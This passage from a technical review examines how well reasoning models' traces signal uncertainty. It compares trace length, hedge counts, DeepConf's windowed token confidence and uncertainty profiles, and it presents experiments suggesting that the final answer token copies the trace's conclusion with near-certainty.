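Even this effect isn't universal, since DeepSeek-R1 had a much lower ECE than V3 on SimpleQA. On factual questions that both models attempted, R1's ECE was 0.179 lower but its accuracy was only 7 percentage points higher, so its stated confidence must have been lower too. Han and colleagues' results for o3 and o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam point the same way, but in both comparisons the models differ in much more than reasoning. Separating the effect of the trace from that of training would require testing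 the same weights on hard recall questions with reasoning on and off, and measuring AUROC as well as ECE.

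## From October 2025: uncertainty read from the trace itself

After a long trace, a model usually gives its answer a probability near 1, so a user learns little from that probability. The trace varies much more. A model may write a few hundred tokens for one question and ten thousand for another, and at many points it gives several next tokens similar probabilities. If most of the uncertainty about an answer lies in which trace the model writes, as in the derivation above, the model resolves that uncertainty token by token as it writes, and the probabilities at those tokens should partly reflect it.

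The token probabilities in a reasoning trace are a noisy measure of uncertainty about the answer. A model may split its probability between "so" and "therefore", which doesn't affect the answer, or between two readings of the question, which may decide it. The two cases can look the same from the probabilities alone.

### Trace length

The simplest signal is the number of tokens in the trace, which doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) ranked each model's answers from the shortest trace to the longest and measured how well that order separated right answers from wrong ones. The paper tested six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, on ten datasets, most of them factual, medical or academic. A later reply, *Reasoning Concentrates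 Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), summarizes the results as AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models.

On average, trace length scored within about 0.03 of stated confidence for every model. It did about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence. The two signals detected partly different errors. When the researchers put both on the same scale and added them, the sum was the best signal in 110 of 120 combinations of 32B model, dataset and prompt.

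One explanation is difficulty, since hard questions take longer and models get more of them wrong. Devic and colleagues checked this on 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had helped sort into difficulty levels. Within each level, length still predicted correctness better than chance. But problems at the same level can differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular model, so the check only partly rules out difficulty.

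Another possible cause is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models. GRPO divides each response's training signal by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This could train the model to write longer responses when it is wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the division isn't needed for the effect. These gains are small, though, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to below 0.57 in both runs.

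The explanation they favour involves forking tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model could easily have written something else. In two reasoning models, the median rank correlation between the number of forking tokens in a trace and its length was well over 0.8. The table shows AUROC for one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B.

| Questions | Trace length | Count of the 50 most uncertain tokens | Count of the best single token | Probability of the whole sequence |
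|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.814 ("maybe") | 0.844 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.799 ("Alternatively") | 0.801 |
| NonambigQA | 0.746 | 0.766 | 0.763 ("maybe") | 0.770 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.616 | 0.628 | 0.619 ("maybe") | 0.625 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.724 | 0.744 |

Counting one word did almost as well as counting every token, but the researchers chose the best word for each dataset after seeing the results, which inflates that column's scores. The last column is the product of all the token probabilities. Each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1, so it tends to fall as the trace grows. The scores in the four columns may be so close because the columns largely measure the same thing.

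### Reasoning training or the kind of question

Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training creates the length signal. Althoubi disputes this with results for eight settings of openly available models, taken from a study of repeated runs. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929. The average was 0.872 for the four reasoning settings and 0.878 for the other four. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and correctness, and counted that prediction as failed.

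However, only the two Gemma models provide direct evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because the other two non-reasoning settings are Qwen3 models that have had this training but are run with thinking switched off. Switching thinking on raised the AUROC of length from 0.838 to 0.868 for the 8B model and from 0.854 to 0.865 for the 32B model, so writing a trace may have helped slightly.

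Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice. Response length varies less on multiple-choice questions. A model guessing among four options is also right a quarter of the time, and nothing in its trace can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. On this account, length scored poorly for the base models in the first study because of the question format, and reasoning training isn't necessary for a strong length signal.

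Format can't explain everything, because Devic and colleagues' datasets included TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which have no answer options. In their training experiment, the AUROC of length on TriviaQA rose from 0.538 before training to 0.683 after training with the GRPO variant, even though the questions stayed the same.

The kind of work a question requires may matter more than whether it is multiple choice. Harder mathematics problems take more steps for any model that writes out its working. A trivia question takes few steps, so an ordinary model may write about the same amount whether or not it has learned the answer. A reasoning model is more likely to go through alternatives when no answer stands out, which lengthens its trace. If so, each paper's finding holds for the kind of question it tested. This could be checked by running a base model and a reasoning model trained from it on both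 kinds of question.

Some of the high values on mathematics may also come from unfinished traces, because Althoubi capped responses at 32,768 tokens. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B reached the cap in 9.2% of its attempts at AIME problems and gave wrong answers in 27.8%, so up to a third of its errors could be cut-off traces, which are the longest by definition. On MATH-500, cut-off traces could account for at most about an eighth of errors.

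Length also transferred less well across benchmarks than the other signals Althoubi compared. For all eight model settings, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500. Two of those four are multiple choice, so the format effect probably explains part of this drop too. A fixed length cut-off would transfer even less well. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B averaged about 5,300 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,100 on AIME, so a limit that suits MATH-500 would reject most answers on AIME.

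### Hedging words

Counting hedges such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in each trace gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B with thinking on, again on MATH-500. Longer traces tend to contain more of these words, so Althoubi then used only the difference between each trace's actual count and the count predicted from its length. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance. Devic and colleagues' word counts may also have worked mainly because they reflected trace length.

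The correction can overshoot. It lowered the AUROC for Gemma-3-12B from 0.467 to 0.148, more likely because many of this model's responses contain no hedges than because hedging was a strong sign of a right answer among responses of equal length. When the hedge counts are all zero, subtracting a prediction based on length leaves only length with its sign reversed. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so reversed length would score 0.107.

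A gentler correction divides the number of hedges by the trace's length. In Althoubi's data, this lowered the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611, which is still above chance. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that on H-ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, wrong attempts had about 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones, after adjustment for trace length, model and puzzle. On the study's other set of tasks, the estimate had the same sign but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. How often a model hedges may therefore carry a little information about correctness beyond what length provides.

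*SELFDOUBT* proposes a related signal, the ratio of hedging to explicit checking. The reasoning is that doubt matters less if the model then checks its work. Both counts grow with the length of the trace, so their ratio should depend on length less than either count alone.

### DeepConf's windowed token confidence

Word counts use only the text. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the token probabilities in a method called DeepConf. It scores many traces for the same problem and drops or stops the low-scoring ones so they don't count in a vote on the answer.

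The first step gives every token a confidence. Take the k most likely tokens at position t, with probabilities pₜ(1) to pₜ(k), and average their negative logarithms:

Cₜ = −(1 / k) × Σⱼ log pₜ(j)

A high value means the model was sure. When one token has nearly all the probability, its negative log probability is near zero, but the other tokens have tiny probabilities, so their negative log probabilities are large and raise the average.

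With k = 3 and natural logarithms, suppose the top three probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005. Then

Cₜ = (0.02 + 4.61 + 5.30) / 3 ≈ 3.3

If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 instead,

Cₜ = (0.92 + 1.20 + 1.61) / 3 ≈ 1.2

The second step averages this confidence over a sliding window of the last n tokens, typically 2,048. The third takes the lowest average anywhere in the trace:

score = minₜ (1 / n) × (Cₜ₋ₙ₊₁ + … + Cₜ)

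Suppose the window is three tokens wide and two traces have these token confidences:

| Trace | Token confidences | Window averages | Mean of all tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3, 3.3, 1.2, 1.2, 3.3, 3.3 | 2.6, 1.9, 1.9, 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| B | 1.2, 3.3, 3.3, 1.2, 3.3, 3.3 | 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The two traces have the same mean, but A scores lower because its uncertain tokens are next to each other. Fu, Wang and colleagues reason that a sustained stretch of low confidence often marks where the reasoning goes wrong, and that a mean over thousands of tokens would hide it. They also tried averaging the lowest 10% of windows, and averaging only the last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence).

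Finally, the method keeps the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of the traces and takes a vote weighted by their scores. A faster version uses 16 complete traces to set a threshold, then stops any later trace whose current window scores below it. This version generated up to 84.7% fewer tokens than running every trace to the end.

On AIME 2025, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was right 91.8% of the time with one trace and 97.0% with a plain majority vote among 512 traces. A vote among the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence reached 99.9%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain over plain voting is less than one problem. On another contest, HMMT 2025, the same filter raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%.

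### An audit of 8,000 traces

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) compared DeepConf's score with trace length alone. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wrote 16 traces for each of 200 problems from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K. Mallappa calculated AUROC within each problem and then averaged across problems, so differences in problem difficulty cannot affect the result. Mallappa also excluded traces that reached the token limit without an answer.

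| Score | MATH500 | MATH500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | – | 0.636 | – |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Learned mix of slow and fast fluctuations | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.644 | 0.601 |

The first row is better evidence on the question about difficulty than Devic and colleagues' levels, because it compares attempts at the same problem, and the shorter ones were still more often right. DeepConf's score predicted correctness no better than length did on either benchmark. After Mallappa subtracted what length predicts, the score was at chance on both.

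This happens partly because the measure takes the minimum over windows, and a longer trace has more windows, so its lowest is usually lower. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly remove this effect if confidence varied independently from token to token, but confidence drifts slowly, so whole windows can be low.

Mallappa showed this within single traces. As the scored part of the trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of the lowest window fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the tokens, which keeps their confidence values but removes the slow drift, reduced the drop to 0.15.

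Filtering also failed to consistently improve voting, whichever score was used. When Mallappa simulated stopping weak traces early on MATH500, the best detector reached 88.4% accuracy with half the full compute, while generating fewer traces reached 90.0%.

These results don't show that DeepConf fails on the larger models and harder contests it was designed for. Only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers, so the 95% interval around 0.486 runs from 0.372 to 0.607. On GSM8K, three quarters of the answered traces were shorter than one window, so their score is just the mean confidence. Correcting for length may also discard real information. If hesitation both lengthens a trace and lowers its confidence, the correction removes the part of that effect shared by length and confidence.

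In wrong traces, confidence fluctuated more from one token to the next. A score based only on these fluctuations remained weakly predictive after the correction, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks, but adding it to length didn't improve on length alone. Wrong traces also contained more reflection words such as "Wait" than correct traces, with 7.7 against 6.9 per thousand tokens on GSM8K and 6.7 against 5.8 on MATH500. This agrees with the H-ARC result on hedging, although the 95% interval for the MATH500 difference reaches zero.

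### How uncertainty changes through a trace

A minimum or a mean discards the order of the values in a trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) instead treats uncertainty as a time series and trains a classifier on its shape.

At every token they calculated three quantities. The first is the entropy over all possible next tokens. The second is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. This quantity is highest when p is 0.5. The third estimates how much p would change if the model's weights were slightly different, and they interpret it as a sign of how well the training data supports that token. They also calculated all three for the model's eventual answer, given only the part of the trace written so far. They summarized each of the six series with five features: its average early, midway and late in the trace, its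 slope, and how closely it followed a straight line.

They tested five small models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. The table gives AUROC for a classifier trained on all 30 features and for Self-Certainty, the mean token confidence that DeepConf was designed to improve on.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
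|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profile's advantage was largest for the two Llama models on GSM8K. For Qwen3 on GSM8K, it did no better than the simple mean. The profile also had the benefit of training on questions with known answers, which Self-Certainty doesn't need.

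Wrong traces were generally more uncertain throughout, and in most of the series their uncertainty fell less from start to finish. Grünefeld and colleagues describe this second finding inconsistently, linking a steeper decline to right answers in their abstract and in most of their detailed analysis, but to wrong answers in their discussion. Whether a straighter decline went with right or wrong answers depended on the model, and Llama-3.1 showed the opposite pattern to the reasoning models.

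In one example, Qwen3 was asked how much more likely one dice result was than another. It correctly calculated the probabilities as 50% and 25%, then considered whether the question meant the difference or the ratio. In the trace where it wrongly chose the ratio, one measure of uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times its surrounding level at that choice. But the largest relative peaks in both traces came at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, where the model was not reasoning.

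The early-detection result is the most useful one for separating uncertainty from length. Features from the first 300 tokens alone reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. If a trace runs for thousands of tokens, those features can't include its final length. This argument is weaker for ordinary models on school mathematics, where the whole answer may fit in about 300 tokens. Comparing the early features with final length on long traces only would show how much the features add.

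### Adding length without adding information

*U-Space* (2026), released in October, addresses the same problem. Across four benchmarks, with three models combined, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one. The two groups still overlapped a great deal, so length is a poor guide to any single answer. Part of the spread on TriviaQA arose because some models write longer traces than others whatever the question. Ranking answers from different models together by trace length could therefore make a wordy model look unsure.

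One test in *U-Space* compares traces of similar length and checks whether an uncertainty score still separates right answers from wrong ones. This is stronger than comparing traces of all lengths, but traces of equal length can still differ in other ways. A second test keeps the question and answer fixed and feeds the model a longer version of the trace, padded with text that gives it no reason to become more or less certain. A score that measures only uncertainty should not change.

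The scores moved in opposite directions, which the paper attributes to how each one combines its values across tokens. Suppose, for example, that a trace has 100 tokens, each with an entropy of 0.5, and someone adds 100 predictable filler tokens, each with an entropy of 0.1. The total entropy rises from 50 to 60, which suggests less certainty, but the average falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which suggests more.

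DeepConf's minimum fails this test because, once a trace is at least one window long, text added at the end can lower the score by creating a new lowest window but can never raise it. Hedges per thousand tokens would fail too, because filler without hedges lowers the rate.

Trace length is therefore the best-supported of these signals, and the evidence that anything else in the trace adds to it is weak. Raw hedge counts and DeepConf's lowest window added nothing detectable once researchers controlled for length. The rate of hedging and the fast fluctuations in confidence seem to add a little, but so far not enough to improve a decision. The uncertainty profiles are the most promising candidate, because they predicted errors from the start of a trace.

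Within those profiles, padding should have the least effect on the series for the eventual answer, because an answer's probability should change little while the model reads irrelevant text. But in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests, classifiers that used only those series did slightly worse than classifiers that used only the next-token series. The next-token series may contain more information about errors, or they may do better partly because they also reflect length.

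## 2026: why the answer token becomes near-certain

The 2025 experiments did not show whether an answer's probability rises because the trace has already stated a conclusion or because of some other effect of writing one. In 2026, several groups tested this by editing, swapping and truncating traces.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, March 2026) named this effect implicit answer conditioning. The probability of the answer token rises because the trace has already settled on the answer. In one example, a model had to read a measurement from an image. The correct answer was 2 inches, but the trace converged on 3, and the probability of "3 inches" rose as it did. By the end, the model only had to repeat its own conclusion, so the high probability reflected how clearly the trace pointed to that answer and was little evidence that the answer was right.

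### Ranking quality in vision-language models

Welch and colleagues studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They tested four ordinary assistants (Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL) with and without a prompt to think step by step. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of the 8B Qwen3-VL trained to write long reasoning traces.

The Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset involves only identifying the kind of animal in a photograph, so reasoning should hardly help. OK-VQA requires outside knowledge about a picture, MathVista requires mathematical reasoning about figures, and MMMU-Pro-Vision contains expert-level questions presented as images.

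They judged each signal mainly by its prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. To calculate it, reject answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and record the error rate among those that remain. Random rejection leaves the error rate unchanged on average, while a good signal makes it fall quickly. PRR compares that improvement with the best possible one:

PRR = (area between the random curve and the signal's curve) / (area between the random curve and the perfect curve)

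If two of five answers are wrong, the error rate starts at 0.4. Rejecting both wrong answers first gives error rates of 0.4, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0 after zero to four rejections. If a signal instead ranks a right answer between the two wrong ones, the rates are 0.4, 0.25, 0.33, 0 and 0. The reductions from 0.4 total 1.35 for the perfect order and 1.02 for the signal. PRR is the second total divided by the first, about 0.75. A negative PRR means the signal does worse than random rejection.

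The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The self-check uses a prompt asking whether the model's answer is correct. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

| Dataset | Signal | PRR, no reasoning | PRR, prompted reasoning | PRR, Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
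| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Answer probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Self-check | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
| OK-VQA | Answer probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| OK-VQA | Self-check | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.190 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Answer probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Self-check | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.112 |
| MathVista | Answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
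| MathVista | Self-check | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |

On MathVista, the Thinking model answered 80.3% of questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary model without reasoning, but its answer probability was almost useless for finding the remaining errors. Prompted reasoning lowered the PRR of answer probability in all 16 combinations of ordinary model and dataset, and worsened ECE in 13.

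The loss of ranking quality is unlikely to come mainly from reasoning correcting the errors that the signal used to detect, because it also occurred where accuracy didn't improve. With prompted reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by three percentage points on the pet photographs and four on OK-VQA, and PRR more than halved on both. InternVL3-9B's accuracy on MathVista fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%, while its PRR dropped from 0.747 to 0.153.

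MMMU-Pro-Vision is a partial exception, because the Thinking model's answer probability kept most of its ranking quality there, with a PRR of 0.357 against 0.123 for prompted reasoning. Averaging the log-probabilities of ten sampled answers worked better in the Thinking model (0.556) than in the ordinary model without reasoning (0.447). The answers are single letters, so the model's reasoning might sometimes reach a result that matches none of the options, which would leave the letter uncertain. Welch and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

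Prompted reasoning raised the self-check's PRR in six of the 16 combinations and lowered it in ten. The largest gain was on MathVista, from 0.491 to 0.711 for Qwen3-VL-32B. The self-check prompt contains the image, the question and the answer, but not the trace that produced the answer. In the reasoning condition, the model writes a new trace before answering "yes" or "no". That trace may well make the verdict near-certain too, but the verdict can be "no", so the self-check can still flag a wrong answer.

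### Evidence that the conclusion causes the rise

Welch and colleagues grouped questions by whether the model's answer was right before and after reasoning. Answer probability tended to rise in all four groups, including those where the answer stayed wrong or became wrong. On MathVista, they also tracked Qwen3-VL-8B's probability for its eventual answer through the prompted trace. The increase from its pre-reasoning level was nearly the same for traces that ended right and traces that ended wrong.

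This fits the explanation, but an equal average rise for right and wrong answers wouldn't by itself make the ranking worse. If right answers went from 0.6 to 0.9 and wrong ones from 0.4 to 0.7, a program could still separate them perfectly. The ranking gets worse when probabilities bunch near 1, or when the size of the rise depends on something unrelated to correctness, such as how plainly the trace states its conclusion.

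One such influence seems to be how often the trace names the answer. Answers that appeared more often in the trace had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. This could also explain Fu and colleagues' anaphylaxis example, where the trace argued against bradycardia but the model then gave it as the answer.

Welch and colleagues argue that trace length doesn't cause the rise, because longer traces had lower answer probabilities even after controlling for correctness. This evidence is weaker, because harder questions get longer traces. On MathVista, answer probability rose as a trace went on, even though longer traces tended to end with lower probabilities.

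In their most direct test, they took about 3,900 OK-VQA traces by Qwen3-VL-8B that contained the model's answer, masked every exact occurrence of it, and measured the probability of the same answer again. Accuracy could not change because the answer stayed fixed. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

| Context for the answer | OK-VQA, PRR | MathVista, PRR |
|---|---|---|
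| No trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Intact trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the trace recovered 94% of the PRR lost through reasoning, while random masking recovered 19%. The answer's presence in the trace is therefore a major cause of the poor ranking on these questions.

On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only 21% of the loss. The rest of a calculation may still make the masked result easy to infer, as in "4 × 6 = [MASK]". A trace can also reach a conclusion without using the exact words of the answer. Both possibilities are compatible with implicit answer conditioning, but masking exact words can't test them.

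The masking test has other limitations. Its control masked randomly chosen tokens, many of which are words like "the" that hardly matter, so masking equally informative words would be a fairer comparison. Masking the answer also makes the model rely more on the image and the question, so the restored ranking may come mostly from what it could judge without a trace. The masked traces came from an ordinary assistant and averaged only 49 tokens on OK-VQA. Welch and colleagues did not mask the Thinking model's traces, which averaged 295 tokens there.

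The effect was most extreme in a final test, where the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B reason through and answer each of 200 MathVista problems several times in the same conversation. After one round, the log-probability of the answer rose close to zero, which means a probability close to 1. Because accuracy was not improving, they attribute the rise to the model's growing tendency to repeat itself.

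### Giving the model another question's trace

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the whole trace instead of masking a few words. Their study, done largely at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks where the answer is a single token. The main tests used CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions and OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the model labels a message "Safe" or "Unsafe".

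They first sampled 64 responses to each question from models without further training. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the answer had a probability above 0.99. Sampling different traces therefore rarely produced a final token with a lower probability.

For the swap, they took a question the model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its trace with one that had led to a different answer on another question in the same dataset. Every model switched to the new trace's answer in at least 92% of cases on every dataset, and the smallest model switched in all cases on moderation. The models usually gave the new answer a probability close to 1.

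Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the final token acts as an extraction step, copying the trace's conclusion without evaluating it. The test strongly supports this, because the inserted reasoning wasn't about the question. The test also makes it unlikely that merely having written a trace causes the near-certainty, since the high probability moved to whichever answer the inserted trace supported.

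The researchers assume that the conflicting trace made the model more uncertain internally, but they didn't measure this. If the model followed the most recently stated label, there may have been no internal uncertainty for the final token's probability to reflect.

### Where a trace settles on its answer

If the final token only copies a conclusion, the important change happens earlier, when the trace reaches that conclusion. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (June 2026) looked for this point in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They cut each trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning, added "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded the probability of the answer's first token.

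They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that increases this probability the most. Suppose the probabilities after six successive sentences are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.97. The boundary is the fourth sentence, which adds 0.81.

In real traces, the answer's probability tends to jump from one level to another, with few sentences leaving it in between. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in that probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest. With each trace rescaled so that 0 was the probability without reasoning and 1 the probability after the full trace, most values on MATH-500 lay near 0 or 1.

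Where the jump occurred depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B typically reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes favoured a different answer with fairly high confidence and later switched. After it, the probability stayed above the halfway level in every trace analysed.

Models still wrote phrases such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it. This may help explain why hedge counts added so little beyond trace length in Althoubi's data. A model may write a hedge while it is still choosing between answers or while it rechecks one it will keep.

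Scalena and colleagues describe the rest of the trace as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the final answer. They tested this on AIME 2025 by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to five. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it.

The comparison is biased towards the researchers' conclusion. When they altered numbers after the boundary, the model still had the intact reasoning before it, but when they altered numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, including any checks that might have corrected the errors. Altering half the numbers after the boundary also changed the answer in 28% of runs, so that part of the trace can still matter.

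The choice of traces is a more serious limitation. The researchers kept only those where the model had answered wrongly without reasoning and where the full trace raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This guarantees that each trace contains a large rise, though not necessarily within one sentence. It also excludes most traces that end in a wrong answer. The study therefore shows how models reach near-certainty when reasoning helps them, but provides little evidence about whether they settle on wrong answers as suddenly.

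Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *TERMINATOR*, which describes a method for ending traces early. They aligned 3,200 traces at the point where each first reached its final answer, whether right or wrong, and averaged the same token confidence that DeepConf uses. The average spiked sharply at that point in mathematics, science and programming, though the spike wasn't readily visible in single traces. Token confidence measures how predictable the next token is, so the spike may show only that the answer was easy to write once the preceding calculation was complete.

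### Runs that disagree are just as certain

If each trace makes its own conclusion near-certain, as implicit answer conditioning implies, a run that reaches an unusual answer should be about as confident as one that reaches the usual answer. In August, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested this prediction with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant. The model answered all 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times each, reasoning for about 600 tokens on average.

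Bahuguna measured the margin, the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next most likely letter. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a margin of m nats corresponds to odds of eᵐ to one:

margin = log p(chosen letter) − log p(best other letter)

odds = p(chosen letter) / p(best other letter) = e^margin

Among runs that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. At least 75.5% had a margin above 10 nats (about 22,000 to one). These figures are minimums because the service returned probabilities for only five tokens at each position, which sometimes left out the other answer letters.

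These odds can't describe the chance of being right, because a single run of this model answers only about 34% of the questions correctly, and two runs that choose different letters can't both be right. The odds do fit the earlier derivation, in which most of the uncertainty is about which trace the model writes.

Bahuguna set the thresholds for this test in advance and applied them to 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used, so the result is unlikely to come from searching the data for a striking pattern. But the test measured certainty only at the answer, so we can only infer that the trace had committed to the answer beforehand. The masking, swapping and truncation experiments support this inference, but they were done on other models.

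When Bahuguna pooled runs from all the questions, the margins were still somewhat informative about correctness. They exceeded 10 nats in 82.0% of correct runs and 76.2% of incorrect ones, a difference of 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9).

The difference disappeared among runs of the same question. On the 186 questions with both correct and incorrect runs, correct runs were 1.4 percentage points less likely to have a margin above 10 nats (interval −5.0 to 2.2). Both findings would hold if the model has larger margins on questions it usually gets right. A high margin would then suggest an easy question, but it does not help choose between runs that disagree about the same question.

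The measure Bahuguna used could have missed part of the signal, because it does not distinguish a margin of 11 nats from one of 30. The median margin was above 20 nats, so the measure leaves out most of the variation among the more confident runs. The result also comes from one small model with no reasoning training. Bahuguna tried to repeat the test on a second model but did not analyse the results because 29% of the responses had hit the token limit.

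### Ordering answers that are all near 1

Near-certain probabilities are poorly calibrated unless nearly all the answers are right. They can still be used to rank answers, because 0.9999 is higher than 0.99.

Suppose a model gets seven of ten answers right and gives the right ones probability 0.9999 and the wrong ones 0.99. AUROC and PRR are both 1, but ECE is 0.297. Mapping 0.9999 to 1 and 0.99 to 0 would make the calibration perfect. The mapping requires precise probabilities, because rounding can erase the differences between them. For example, 0.9999 and 0.996 both round to 1.00 at two decimal places. Logprobs preserve such differences better.

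Saturated probabilities can still rank answers usefully, but they don't always, as results for the Thinking model in the study by Welch and colleagues show. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its accuracy and ECE imply an average answer probability of about 0.99 on MathVista and 0.999 on MMMU-Pro-Vision. Its probabilities were therefore at least as saturated on MMMU-Pro-Vision, yet its PRR was 0.357 there and only 0.011 on MathVista.

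The Qwen3 models in the Amazon study fall between these cases. Before any further training, they gave almost every sampled answer a probability above 0.99, but their AUROC on the two moderation datasets was between 0.66 and 0.72. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found a similar result after step-by-step reasoning. Small differences between probabilities near 1 can help identify errors, but how much they help has to be measured for each model and kind of question.

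### Training the answer token to express doubt

Yaldiz and colleagues also tried to restore calibration through training. They started from GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ordinary GRPO improved accuracy but left almost all the probabilities near 1. ECE fell largely because accuracy rose.

They attribute this failure to the lack of hesitant answers in the model's samples, which leaves GRPO no better-calibrated behaviour to reinforce. The reward is probably a more basic obstacle, because it depends only on whether the answer is right. A correct answer earns the same reward at a probability of 0.7 as at 0.999. The researchers note that GRPO would push a well-calibrated 0.7 upwards whenever the answer was correct.

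Their method trains the answer token separately. GRPO still trains the reasoning, but a second loss sets a target for the probabilities of the answer options. If the answer is right, the target puts all the probability on it. If the answer is wrong, the target divides the probability equally among the options. The researchers chose an equal split because pushing the wrong answer's probability any lower could make the model output a different option from the one its trace supports.

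The table shows ECE after ordinary GRPO and after GRPO with the added loss. The models trained on examples from CommonsenseQA or OpenAI Moderation, and the other two datasets test whether the benefit carries over.

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.244 → 0.160 | 0.170 → 0.129 | 0.148 → 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.115 → 0.053 | 0.067 → 0.019 | 0.049 → 0.018 |
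| OpenAI Moderation | 0.122 → 0.087 | 0.110 → 0.071 | 0.107 → 0.071 |
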